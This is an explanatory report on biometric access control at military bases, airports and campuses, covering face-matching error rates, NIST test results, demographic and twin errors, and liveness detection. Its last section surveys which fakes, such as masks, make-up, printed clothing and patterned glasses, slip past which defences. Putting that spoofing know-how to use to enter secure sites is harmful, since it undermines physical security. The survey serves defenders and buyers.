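# AI Systems That Guard and Identify People at Secure Facilities

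## What an automated gatekeeper decides and how its errors are counted

An automated gatekeeper is a system that decides who may enter a protected place, or advises the person who decides. The familiar kind reads a card and releases a lock. Newer kinds use biometrics, comparing a person's face, fingerprint or iris with a stored record. Some sites connect these systems to cameras with software that looks for people who got in another way. Military bases, airports, data centres and universities use or test automated gatekeepers, mostly alongside cards and guards.

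The decision at the door is a series of smaller ones. Software makes some of them and people make others, and a mistake in one can undo sound work in the rest.

### From enrolment to the guard's response

A secure site first separates employees from intruders at enrolment, when someone decides who has a right to enter, before any camera is involved. At Fort Jackson, a US Army post in South Carolina, the army decides what disqualifies a visitor. Visitors without a defence identity card submit their name, social security number and identity number through a web portal. According to DVIDS's *Fort moving to automated pre-registration for post access* (2026), software then automates the background check against the National Crime Information Center, a federal crime database, and links an approved pass to the visitor's driving licence for scanning at the gate.

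A site that uses biometrics also needs a stored reference for the trait itself. The University of Kentucky is testing face readers from the company Alcatraz. Its police chief, Joe Monroe, said in LEX 18's *University of Kentucky tests AI facial scanning for campus building access* that the reader reduces the geometry of a face to a number and stores no picture. Engineers call such a record a template. Every later match depends on the template, so if an impostor enrols under someone else's name, a more accurate matcher will admit him more reliably.

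The employee claims an identity by tapping a card, and the software compares her face on camera with the record for that identity. This is called verification, or 1:1 matching. The university's police protect their evidence room this way, with a lock that requires both a credential and a face. In identification, or 1:N matching, the employee only looks at the camera, and the software has to search all N enrolled records for her.

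The industry blurs the line between one-to-one matching and searching. Students at a Kentucky residence hall can enter by face alone, and CampusIDNews' *University of Kentucky pilots facial authentication for residence hall access* describes the process as a one-to-one match, which the vendor prefers to call "facial authentication". But at a shared entrance, the system must search a pool of enrolled faces unless something else, such as a phone in the student's pocket, identifies the student. The vendor's label does mark a real difference from a police search, since the pool is closed and students choose to join it. The pool can still be large. Alcatraz is raising its limit to 100,000 profiles per deployment, according to Biometric Update's *Alcatraz expands biometric access control feature set, customer base*.

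Either way, the comparison yields a similarity score, and the software declares a match if the score reaches a threshold that people chose beforehand. The system must then open the lock. Biometric Update's *Security, ruggedness key for reliable biometric physical access control tools* describes the Alcatraz reader as sitting between the badge reader and the door's control panel. The face check therefore works with the existing lock system, and nobody on site has to approve each entry.

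At vehicle gates, a person has stayed closer to the decision. IAPP's *Army plans facial recognition at automated checkpoints* (2021) describes a US Army plan in which the guard would see a photograph of the driver with an "access granted" or "access denied" response. ID Tech reported that in the pilot at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, drivers whom the software could not identify still had to present an ID for manual inspection. Fort Riley's *DES Facial Recognition Trifold* describes a lane in which registered drivers enter without stopping. The guard in such a lane deals mainly with exceptions instead of checking everyone.

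When the software wrongly refuses the employee, she can try again or use another method. The University of Kentucky keeps cards and phones working at the residence hall for this reason. The fallback also determines how secure the door is. Someone with a stolen card can bypass the face reader at the residence hall, but not the one at the evidence room.

The intruder is not enrolled, so the system finds no match for him. He may wait for the employee and follow her in on her single authorisation, which is called tailgating. Alcatraz says its reader detects the second person and alerts the access-control system, a function Kentucky is also evaluating. The alert does not stop the intruder, who is already inside by the time somebody reads it, so cameras and people are then needed to deal with him.

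Sites differ in how much of the watching they leave to software. Monroe's *Campus safety and security* (University of Kentucky, 2026) describes alarms on doors that should not be propped open, and residence-hall staff who follow live camera feeds on a tablet. LEX 18's *A look inside the University of Kentucky's new security operations center* describes a centre where police can call up any of 5,000 cameras. Officers cannot watch 5,000 feeds at once, which is the main argument for letting software choose which ones deserve attention. The South Korean army's peacekeeping camp at Bor, in South Sudan, uses software this way. 오's *한빛부대에 유엔 PKO 첫 '스마트캠프'… 경계·통신·군수 통합관리*, published by the Korean outlet Newspim, recounts a demonstration at an opening ceremony in which smart cameras picked out an intruder, followed by a warning and a response on the ground. The demonstration establishes the intended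 sequence but not the error rates. After the warning, people have to judge whether the intruder is real and how to respond.

### Where these systems work now

Scott Air Force Base in Illinois opened one gate lane to face recognition in July 2023 for volunteers who wanted an alternative to a PIN (Scott Air Force Base, *Facial Recognition*, 2023). Fort Riley, in Kansas, scheduled its own lane for about 19 December 2025, though the U.S. Army's *The Automated Installation Entry (AIE) System* gives early 2026 for Fort Riley and Fort Bragg together. In the Army document, an official named Palgutt claims that vetting has improved because the software identifies people "much more efficiently than a guard looking at a photo". The software may be more efficient, but showing that it is also more accurate would require error rates for both the software and the guard.

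South Korea's army buys on a larger scale. In October 2024 Union Community received a contract worth about 10 billion won to automate the control of people and vehicles at 28 army units, according to ZDNet Korea's *유니온커뮤니티, 100억 규모 '육군본부 출입통제체계 구축' 단독 수주*. On 7 October 2026 the firm, now called Union Biometrics, announced a contract worth 17.1 billion won, about $12.8 million, to connect access control, video monitoring, servers and networks across army units nationwide. 이's *유니온바이오메트릭스, 171억원 육군 사업 단독 수주* puts the firm's military orders since 2020 at about 42.9 billion won. Biometric Update's *Union Biometrics scores major military, financial sector deals* gives 37.4 billion for army-related contracts, which may be a narrower count. The equipment includes fingerprint scanners that use a heart-rate sensor to detect fake fingers.

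The same army wants to stop using keys for its weapons and ammunition. Its August 2026 plan, reported by 오 in *육군, 2031년까지 3개 보급단 '1등급 스마트 물류센터' 전환*, combines army phones, short-range radio and biometric checks. Three units will try it first, and the army aims to extend it to every unit by 2034.

Airport interest in biometric readers has spread from passengers to staff-only doors. The National Safe Skies Alliance, a non-profit funded by the Federal Aviation Administration, evaluates security products under live airport conditions. Its *Report List 2021–2026* (2026) includes seven face readers, all dated 2024: four at Honolulu, two at Hilton Head Island and one at Punta Gorda in Florida. Honolulu also tried a fingerprint reader and an iris reader that year. The list gives only titles, and Biometric Update's *Alcatraz facial biometric system tested at Honolulu airport for restricted-area access*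 notes that the report on the Alcatraz reader is open only to qualified airport personnel. A vendor can therefore announce that its product completed the evaluation, but the public cannot learn how well it did. A test at an airport also does not mean that the airport went on to rely on the device.

There is even less public evidence about data centres. Alcatraz says AI data centres are among the places that use its reader, and Biometric Update's account of Union Biometrics mentions installations at data centres in France. Both statements appear to come from companies that sell the equipment. The Kentucky trial is better documented and much more modest. Enrolment is voluntary, and the technology covers a handful of campus buildings and residence halls.

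Goode Intelligence, an analyst firm that publishes a buyer's guide with Biometric Update, expects revenue from biometric access control to exceed $9.84 billion by 2028. Biometric Update's *ROC launches biometric physical access control software as enterprise market heats up* reports a Goode Intelligence forecast of $16.3 billion by 2031. These figures should be treated like vendors' claims because the guide features companies that sell the products. Spending forecasts also do not measure whether the systems keep the right people out.

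### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Face-matching software can wrongly match images of two different people or fail to match two images of the same person. In *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), NIST, the US standards institute that tests this software, explains how testers count each type of error.

To measure the false match rate (FMR), testers run the software on many pairs of photographs of different people and divide the number of scores at or above the threshold by the number of pairs. The two people in a pair should be of similar age, sex and ethnicity, because pairing an old man with a young woman would make the software look better than it is. To measure the false non-match rate (FNMR), testers run the software on pairs of photographs of the same person and calculate the share of scores below the threshold.

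An invented example shows how lowering one error rate can raise the other. Ten comparisons of a person with themselves give scores of 58, 67, 74, 79, 83, 86, 88, 91, 94 and 97. Ten comparisons of different people give scores of 12, 18, 23, 29, 34, 41, 47, 55, 63 and 72.

| Threshold | Different people, wrongly matched | FMR | Same person, wrongly rejected | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55, 63, 72 | 30% | none | 0% |
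| 60 | 63, 72 | 20% | 58 | 10% |
| 70 | 72 | 10% | 58, 67 | 20% |
| 80 | none | 0% | 58, 67, 74, 79 | 40% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 80 rejects every stranger but also rejects four of the ten honest attempts. No threshold eliminates both errors here, because the most similar pair of strangers (72) scores higher than the least similar pair of images of one person (58). Better software reduces the overlap between the two groups of scores, and the threshold only affects whether the remaining overlap leads the site to admit strangers or reject honest users.

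A score of 80 does not mean an 80% probability that two faces belong to the same person, and NIST warns against reading it that way. Developers use different scales, some from 0 to 1 and others up to 10,000, and the right threshold often changes from one version of an algorithm to the next. A site that installs an update and keeps its old threshold may change its error rates without knowing it. The terms "false accept rate" and "false reject rate" are also not synonyms for FMR and FNMR, because the international standard uses them only for whole transactions, in which a person may make several attempts. Allowing three tries at a door makes both an honest employee and an impostor more likely to get in.

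Searching adds a further problem. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not enrolled that nonetheless return somebody, and every extra record in the database is another chance for a stranger to resemble someone. If each comparison were independent of the others, the rate would be

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With a hypothetical FMR of 1 in 100,000, a search through 1,000 records would return a false match about 1% of the time, and a search through 100,000 records would do so about 63% of the time. Real systems depart from this formula because FPIR also depends on who is in the database, and NIST finds that the underlying FMR can be calculated from FPIR for only some algorithms. Even so, false matches become more likely as the database grows, so a threshold that suits checking one face against one card may be far too lax for searching the records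 of a whole campus.

Which error does more harm depends on what the match is for. At an entrance, a false match may let a stranger in, while a false non-match makes an employee try again. When the system checks visitors against a watchlist of people the site wants to keep out, a false match flags an innocent visitor. NIST cites the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system produced thousands of false-positive matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission.

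### Why most alarms can be false

Error rates describe the system. A guard with an alarm on the screen needs a different number, namely the chance that this alarm concerns a real threat. That is the predictive value:

PV = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of real threats among all the people or events the system checks. The detection rate, d, is the share of threats that set off an alarm, and the false alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless cases that set one off. The top line counts true alarms and the bottom line counts all alarms.

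If software checks 10,000 people at a site and 10 of them are real threats, p is 0.001. If the software catches 90% of threats and raises a false alarm on 1% of everyone else, it will catch 9 of the 10 threats and stop about 100 of the 9,990 harmless people. Only 9 of the roughly 109 alarms are real, a predictive value of about 8%, so a guard who dismissed every alarm would be right about 11 times out of 12.

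The software in this example performs as its makers promised, and most alarms are false because most people are harmless. Raising d to 100% would increase the predictive value only to about 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would increase it to about 47%. Ten threats in 10,000 people is also a high estimate for most office doors. At one in 100,000, with the original detection and false alarm rates, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real.

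The formula also applies to refusals at a door. There the threat is an impostor, d is the share of impostors the reader refuses, and f is the share of honest users it refuses by mistake. A site can measure d and f in a trial, but p is harder to estimate because the site rarely knows how many impostors try the door, and that number can jump when someone decides to attack.

### Error, deception and misplaced reliance

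Three sorts of failure run through the chain, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

FMR, FNMR and FPIR measure errors that occur when nobody is trying to fool the software, such as when a stranger happens to resemble an employee or an employee arrives with the sun behind her. Better matching and a better choice of threshold reduce these errors, and large tests can estimate how often they occur.

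Those rates do not cover deliberate deception. FMR measures errors on zero-effort impostors, people who present their own undisguised faces. A very low FMR is therefore no evidence of how the system handles someone who holds a photograph or mask up to the sensor (a presentation attack) or feeds false images into the data path behind the camera (an injection attack). The rates also omit tailgating, which deceives no sensor, because the reader correctly identifies the employee and the intruder follows them in. Attackers look for a weak point and reuse it once they find it, so their successes are not scattered the way chance errors are.

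Misplaced reliance is a human failure. A guard at the vehicle lane may come to trust an "access granted" message instead of looking at the driver, a habit psychologists call automation bias. After a hundred false alarms, the same guard may ignore a real one. Organisations can also make this mistake when they remove a human check because a machine seems to have taken it over. Seoul Shinmun's *軍 불침번 사라지나...국방부 “CCTV로 대체 가능”* (2026) describes a draft South Korean defence ministry rule from July 2026 that would let commanders at battalion level and above drop the barracks night watch where cameras, patrols and similar checks achieve its purpose. The watch, normally two soldiers at a time, mainly counts the sleeping soldiers so that the unit can react at once to an accident or a desertion. A corridor camera will record a soldier who walks out at night, but the unit can react at once only if someone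 or something is monitoring the live footage.

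## How reliably software matches faces at a door

A face reader checks whether the face in front of the camera belongs to someone on record. Given a good photograph, the leading programs wrongly reject at most about one genuine user in 500 while matching almost no strangers. Even the best program does much worse when the photograph is poor. Photograph quality depends largely on conditions at the site: where the camera is mounted, what light falls on the door and how people stand.

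### From a photograph to a decision

Patrick Grother, who works on NIST's face tests, describes the steps of face matching in *Face Recognition* (2026). The software first detects a face in the image and aligns it by turning and scaling it so that the eyes and mouth fall in standard positions. A neural network then converts the aligned face into a list of numbers, or vector. The system stores this vector as a template at enrolment, and the reader computes a new one each time the employee arrives.

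No number in the list stands for the width of a nose or anything else a person could name. Developers train the network on photographs of many people and adjust it until two pictures of one person give similar vectors and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the vectors, so only their direction affects the score. Suppose the employee's stored template is (3, 4, 0) and today's image gives (4, 3, 0). The score is 24/25, or 0.96. A stranger whose face gives (0, 3, 4) scores 12/25, or 0.48. With a threshold of 0.8, the software accepts the employee and rejects the stranger. Real templates are far longer than three numbers, but the calculation is the same.

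Almost all the progress has been in the network that produces the vectors. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, and one gave a score so low that 48% of pairs of strangers would score at least as high. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would reach. A site with an old reader that still runs its original software may therefore be using much less accurate software than current results suggest.

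### What NIST's latest results show

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation tests developers' software on photographs the developers never see. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* interprets NIST's results as of 19 October 2026, which cover one algorithm from each of 451 developers. Neurotechnology sells face-matching software and has an algorithm in the test, so its choice of what to praise deserves some suspicion, but the figures below are NIST's measurements.

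| Photographs compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
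| Border photograph and unattended kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

For each row, NIST sets every algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches the stated share of strangers, then counts how often it rejects the right person.

Visa photographs are posed, frontal and evenly lit. At the border, an officer points a webcam at a cooperative traveller, often in a hurry and sometimes with strong light behind the face. Nobody operates the kiosk camera, and many of its pictures show faces tilted downwards. Some cut off part of the face or include other people in the background. The best false rejection rate is about 24 times higher in the kiosk row than in the visa row. The poorer pictures probably have a larger effect than this, because the kiosk test allows ten times as many false matches, which should make rejections rarer.

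Switching between leading algorithms changes much less. On kiosk images, Neurotechnology's false rejection rate is 3.78% and the leader's is 3.34%, so a site that switched to the leader would avoid about one false rejection in nine. The best results have also changed little over time. For matching visa photographs against border photographs, the best result was 0.16% in March 2023 and is 0.14% now. The gap is wider for turned heads, where Neurotechnology's 0.96% is four times the leader's rate, so a site whose users glance sideways at the reader has a reason to compare even good products.

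The choice of software still matters. The median developer's software rejects the right person in 4.70% of border comparisons, about 17 times the best rate. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, in another edition of the results, an algorithm from Iris ID ranked 112th on the same kind of photographs with a rate of 1.08%. A vendor that advertises "NIST-tested" software tells the buyer almost nothing, since NIST tests whatever developers submit and Grother stresses that the benchmark is not a certification. A high rank is better evidence, but only if it comes from a test of the task the buyer needs. The "top performance" that IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August was in NIST's test of searches, and a buyer who wants to check one face against one card needs the results for one-to-one comparisons.

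The table has no figures for office doors. A door reader, like a kiosk, usually has no operator. But employees, unlike travellers, use it every day and learn where to stand, and managers can require a good enrolment photograph and keep the camera out of the sun. A well-designed door reader should therefore match faces more reliably than the kiosks in the table, though each site has to measure by how much.

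### Light, pose and a face on a T-shirt

Engineers use the term "capture envelope" for the range of conditions in which they expect face recognition to work. Grother gives limits of about 8 degrees for tilting the head towards a shoulder and 5 degrees for turning it sideways or nodding it up or down. Light, blur, resolution, closed eyes and anything covering the face also affect whether an image falls within the envelope.

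Good software often succeeds far outside those limits. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search for it with other photographs of himself. Photographs with his face in shadow, pitched by 55 degrees or turned by 90 degrees still returned the portrait as the top match with a high score. Most or all of the algorithms failed on a few pictures. A test of one man's face cannot establish an error rate, but it explains why vendors' demonstrations look so impressive.

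Poor images mostly cause false rejections, which are a nuisance, but they can also cause false matches. Grother gives an example in which a 32-by-24-pixel image received a high similarity score when compared with a larger image of someone else. Grother also shows results in which the rates of false rejections and false matches both rise as the head turns. A threshold that yields one false match in 100,000 on good portraits may yield more on bad ones. Checking image quality and retaking bad images is therefore a security measure as well as a convenience.

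Airports show how hard it is to keep people within the conditions in which face matching works reliably. Biometric Update's *HID makes the case for airport biometrics built for real-world conditions* reports on a webinar by HID, a company that sells face readers. Sunlight through a terminal window can wash out images for ten minutes at a time. Passengers arrive in hats, in wheelchairs or so close together that several faces enter one frame. HID proposes a fixed camera with automatic exposure and a field of view wide enough for tall and seated travellers. In HID's own demonstration, the device worked despite glare and a hat but not with a face mask. The company claims excellent results at major US airports, but it names neither the airports nor the third party that it says verified the data.

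The same webinar discussed a traveller in Indonesia whom a passport gate refused because his T-shirt had David Bowie's face on it. He made five attempts at three gates. The screen kept directing him to an official, but he couldn't find one. HID's Matthew Insley argued that the gates had worked correctly, since the camera detected two faces and the rules forbid two people to pass through together.

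Insley has a point. The trouble arose at detection, before any comparison, so a more accurate matcher would not have helped. The problem is not unique to this case. NIST (2021) found pictures of faces on T-shirts, tattoos and wall photographs among its own test images, and the measured miss rates of all algorithms fell once it excluded these and some profile views. A site could relax the rule against two faces, but that rule also helps catch someone who squeezes in beside an employee. A better remedy is to have a person nearby who can look at the T-shirt.

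### One site over a year

Percentages this small are easier to judge when applied to a year of traffic. Suppose a site has 2,000 staff who each pass the reader 4 times a day, 250 days a year. That makes 2,000,000 genuine attempts a year, or 1,000 per employee. Suppose also that ten impostors a year (an invented number) try the door with someone else's card and their own undisguised faces.

| NIST result applied to the door | FNMR | False rejections a year | Per employee | Refusals for each impostor refused |
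|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and border, best | 0.14% | 2,800 | 1.4 | about 280 |
| Visa and border, median | 0.78% | 15,600 | 7.8 | about 1,560 |
| Border and kiosk, best | 3.34% | 66,800 | 33 | about 6,700 |
| Border and kiosk, median | 13.17% | 263,400 | 132 | about 26,300 |

At the lowest rate, an employee is wrongly rejected once or twice a year and probably forgets it. At 3.34%, the site has 267 rejections every working day. Only about one refusal in 6,700 over the year involves an impostor, so a guard called to each one would almost never find a real threat. At 13.17%, each employee is rejected about every other day, and people would start propping the door open.

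The calculation assumes that NIST's rates hold at the door and that nobody gets a second try. Real readers allow retries, which help a good deal. If second attempts failed independently of first ones, the failure rate would drop from 3.34% to 0.11%, and only about 2,200 of the 2,000,000 entries a year would begin with two failures in a row. But the second attempt usually takes place in the same light, at the same height and with the same scarf, so the failures are probably not independent. The yearly number of employee rejections after retries should fall between 2,200 and 66,800, and two sites with identical readers could fall at opposite ends of that range.

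The impostors hardly affect the totals because the software refuses nearly all of them. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the chance that any of the ten gets in during a year is about 1 in 10,000. Even at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the site would expect to admit one about once in a thousand years. For a door that requires both a card and a face, a very strict threshold therefore delays employees and adds little protection against strangers who happen to look like the cardholder. It may still be justified, because impostors can choose whose card they steal and the average FMR can badly understate the risk for some pairs of people. The calculation also leaves out deliberate fakes.

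### Searching the whole staff list

A door that works by face alone has to search the whole list, so the risk of a false match grows with the length of the list. With an FMR of 1 in 1,000,000, the formula FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N gives a false positive rate of about 0.2% per search when N is 2,000, and about 9.5% when N is 100,000. If the same ten impostors try this door without a card, the smaller site admits one by chance about once in 50 years, and the larger site admits about one a year. To reach a rate of 0.2%, the larger site would need an FMR of about 1 in 50 million, which is much stricter than the levels in NIST's table and would turn away more of its own staff.

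The software can also mistake an employee for a colleague. If both have access, the door will still open, but the record will show the wrong name. If the colleague has wider access rights, the employee may get into a room she isn't allowed to enter.

The formula assumes that all N comparisons are independent and have the same chance of error, but neither assumption holds exactly. All the comparisons in a search use the same new image, so if it is blurred, or if the algorithm handles that sort of face badly, many scores may rise together. For a given average FMR, this clustering means that fewer searches produce a false match than the formula predicts, but the same people are likely to account for a large share of the errors.

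The mix of people in the database matters too. NIST splits the calculation by group:

FPIR for group i = 1 − (1 − FMR_i1)^n1 × (1 − FMR_i2)^n2 × …

Here n1 is the number of enrolled people in group 1, and FMR_i1 is the rate at which the software wrongly matches members of group i with members of group 1. In a hypothetical example from NIST, the database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in 10 million, and it never matches a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not enrolled then returns a false match about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though the database contains fewer women.

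Some software does not make N separate comparisons. One method adjusts each score using the others, so the score for a pair of faces depends on who else is enrolled. Another arranges the templates in a graph and follows links towards the most similar ones, which is much faster. NIST finds that some systems hold their false positive rate roughly steady as the database grows, which the formula does not predict. These designs make scores harder to interpret, and removing a former employee from the system may require more than erasing one record.

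Errors in a database's records can also look like matching errors. Grother explains that in NIST's database of 12 million mugshots, some of the highest similarity scores between supposedly different people come from one person enrolled under two identities. A workplace that re-enrols staff under new numbers could create the same problem. For all these reasons, a large site should test searches on its own database rather than multiply up a one-to-one result.

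### Whose faces the software confuses

A single FMR is an average over pairs of people, and it hides large differences among them. NIST has reported these differences for years, and its *Face Technology Evaluations* describes a December 2019 report that covered nearly 200 algorithms.

The false match rate (FMR) of one algorithm from the developer Innovatrics varied widely between demographic groups. NIST tested it on good frontal portraits, with the threshold set for a nominal FMR of 0.00003, about 1 in 33,000, and looked at pairs of people of the same sex, age group and country of birth. The software wrongly matched about 1 pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

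Algorithms generally produce more false matches among women, people born in Africa and Asia, the old, and the very young, though there are exceptions. NIST uses country of birth only as a stand-in for ethnicity. The size of the gap varies a lot by product. In the search test, one result shows a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while another shows no group above three times the Eastern European women's rate. Part of the larger gap arises because the database held about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. If false matches rise in proportion to the number of people enrolled, adjusting for this difference still leaves a gap of roughly sixtyfold.

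NIST's *FRTE Demographics* traces false matches and false rejections to different causes. False matches occur even with excellent pictures, because an algorithm may give systematically higher scores to pairs of faces from one group, for example when its training photographs included too few of them. False rejections depend far more on photography. Poor lighting underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very short people from above and very tall people from below. A site can correct its lighting and camera mount, but not the data used to train the algorithm.

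Canmetin and colleagues criticise NIST for testing on images too ideal to represent real use. NIST concedes that it does not hold every kind of bad picture, but replies that the large differences in false matches appear even without bad pictures. The reply is convincing, but it does not show what happens to those differences at a dim or crowded door. NIST says that poor images may widen or narrow them, depending on the algorithm.

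When the software at a door wrongly accepts an intruder, it harms the site and the employee whose name goes into the entry record. An impostor with a stolen card is most likely to be accepted if the card's owner is of the same sex and of similar age and origins, and if the software performs poorly on that group. For those two people, the false match rate of 1 in 33,000 in the product's documentation could be closer to 1 in 100.

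A system normally applies one threshold to everyone, since it has no reliable way to adjust to each face. NIST recommends basing that threshold on the group with the highest false positive rate. This protects the worst-affected employees, but it raises the score that everyone else must reach and so produces more false rejections. Choosing an algorithm with smaller differences between groups avoids much of that increase. Many sites instead accept the supplier's recommended threshold, which the supplier may have calibrated on a population quite unlike the site's staff.

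### Twins and the passing years

Face-matching software can almost never tell identical twins apart. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, tested algorithms on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins, some from a twins' festival and the rest from immigration records. They set the threshold to allow one false match in 10,000 ordinary same-sex pairs. At that threshold, five of the more accurate algorithms wrongly matched identical twins in more than 99% of comparisons, fraternal twins of the same sex in 78% to 85%, and fraternal twins of different sexes in 3% to 16%.

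A stricter threshold does not solve the problem of identical twins. Their images score almost as high as two images of one person, so a threshold that separated them would reject too many honest users to be useful. Hanaoka and colleagues found that algorithms that did better on mugshots did no better on same-sex twins. The few algorithms that kept identical twins apart were poor ones that also failed to match two images of the same twin. Comparing fine skin texture, which differs between twins, might help, but many networks shrink the image before analysing it and lose that detail.

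Identical twins pose a risk that is small for most sites and easy to overlook. Grother puts the share of Americans who are an identical twin at 0.7%, which would be about 14 people among 2,000 staff. Each may have a twin whom the face reader would accept, and who could then walk in unless the door also requires a card. Consumer products have the same weakness. Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for its Face ID phone lock but warns that the rate is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

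Ageing, by contrast, has become a minor problem for adults. In NIST's October results, the lowest error rate for mugshots taken at least 12 years apart was the same as the lowest for mugshots in general. The median developer's error rate was higher across the long gap, at 0.61% against 0.44%. Grother still lists very long gaps between photographs, children's faces and injuries among the causes of remaining errors. A workplace that takes a new photograph at each badge renewal should seldom have such long gaps, though an employee who returns after facial surgery may need to enrol again.

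### Fingerprints, irises and palm veins

A site worried about twins or bad light could scan fingerprints or irises instead of faces. Identical twins differ in both, and sunlight behind an employee doesn't change either one.

Fingerprint matching can be very accurate in large searches. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports a NIST result in which Idemia's software searched 1.6 million images of index fingers. It missed 0.03% of the people who were enrolled, at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower. NIST designed that test around police, border and enrolment databases. Employees may use a door reader with wet or dirty fingers, so the result is better treated as a best case.

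NIST's *IREX 10* runs a similar open test of iris searches, and ranks developers by how many enrolled people their software misses at a false positive rate of 1%. That rate is at least ten times the one in Idemia's fingerprint result, so a buyer cannot compare the two scores directly. An iris camera also needs a sharp, close view of the eye, and according to Grother, brown eyes require near-infrared light.

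Palm-vein readers also use infrared light, to record the pattern of blood vessels under the skin. Grother's overview of NIST's biometric tests covers face, fingerprint, iris, tattoo and voice, but not palm veins. A buyer comparing vein readers with face readers therefore has no equivalent NIST table for checking vendors' accuracy figures, and has reason to treat those figures with caution.

Face recognition remains attractive at doors because employees don't have to touch anything and a cheap camera is enough. But a face is easier to copy than a fingerprint or an iris. Grother notes that anyone can photograph a face in public or find a picture of one on a company website, whereas a usable image of a fingerprint or an iris is hard to get.

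## Spoofing the sensor and detecting the attempt

Presentation attack detection (PAD) is the part of the system meant to recognise fakes such as photographs, videos on a tablet and masks. Vendors usually sell it as "liveness detection". It is separate from matching, and a system can be excellent at one and poor at the other.

### Why a good copy matches

The FMR covers only impostors who show their own faces, so it does not apply to those who present photographs of cardholders. Developers train a matcher to match any two pictures of the same person, regardless of lighting or camera, so a matcher that accepts a picture of an employee's printed photograph is working as designed.

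*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which matchers accepted more than 90% of printed and replayed faces, with a few exceptions. One algorithm that accepted fewer of these fakes also rejected many genuine users at the same threshold. The results suggest that more accurate matchers are, if anything, easier to fool with a photograph. Most algorithms also accepted more than 78% of three-dimensional masks.

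A stricter threshold helps only when the copy is imperfect. In another experiment that Ibsen and colleagues cite, researchers tried custom silicone masks of eight people on two commercial systems. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the systems accepted up to 28.2% of the attacks; at the stricter rate of 0.01%, they accepted none. The masks presumably resembled their subjects less closely than a photograph would, and a site cannot rely on future masks being equally poor.

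In an impersonation attack, someone tries to open a door by passing as a particular employee, or as any employee if the door uses face recognition alone. In an evasion attack, someone, such as a person on a watchlist, tries to avoid being recognised. Evasion requires no likeness to anyone, so a surgical mask may be enough. It doesn't open a locked door, which stays shut when the software finds no match. It matters where a site screens visitors against a list of banned people, and at enrolment, where someone might register a second time under another name.

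NIST's main test of PAD treated impersonation and evasion as separate tasks. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) found that software was generally worse at detecting the same fakes in the evasion task. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine faces, the best algorithm missed no silicone masks in the impersonation task and 5% in the evasion task. Part of that gap may arise because only 27 of the 82 algorithms attempted the evasion task.

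### The cue behind each defence

Fakes differ in which features of a real face they lack. A printed photograph is flat and still. A video on a tablet moves, but the screen is flat and has its own pixel pattern. A rigid mask has the shape of a face, but its expression doesn't change, while a flexible silicone mask moves with the wearer's face. Make-up changes the appearance of a living face. Printed clothing shows a second face on the wearer's chest, and an optical illusion can lay a reflected face over the real scene.

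| Defence | Cue | Attacks it can expose | Attacks it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture in an ordinary image | Screen patterns, blur, odd colour or glare | Prints, screen replays, many masks | Make-up, and materials missing from the training pictures |
| Natural movement in video | Blinks and changes of expression | Prints, rigid masks | Replayed video, silicone masks, make-up |
| Pulse in video | Slight colour changes in skin with each heartbeat | Prints, screen replays, masks that hide the skin | Make-up that leaves skin visible |
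| Challenge and response | A requested blink or turn of the head | Prints, pre-recorded video | Silicone masks, make-up |
| Depth sensing | The three-dimensional shape of a face | Flat prints and screens | Masks, make-up, curved printed cloth |
| Infrared sensing | The way a surface reflects infrared light | Most screens, materials unlike skin | Materials that reflect much as skin does, light make-up |
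| Position check | A face located where the head should be | Faces printed on clothing | Any fake at head height |
| A second trait | A matching fingerprint or iris as well | A fake of the face alone | An attacker who has copied both |

Liveness detection checks for signs of life but does not establish who is in front of the sensor, a weakness that recurs throughout the last column. It works against photographs because they are lifeless. A person in make-up or a silicone mask is alive, blinks, and turns his head when prompted, so the test can correctly find signs of life without detecting the disguise.

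Some attacks do not imitate a face. Ibsen and colleagues describe an experiment with glasses printed with a pattern that pushed a matcher's result towards a chosen person. In a small test, the matcher misidentified the wearer as that person in about 68% of video frames on average. Checking for a copied face would do little to stop this attack, but requiring employees to remove their glasses would help.

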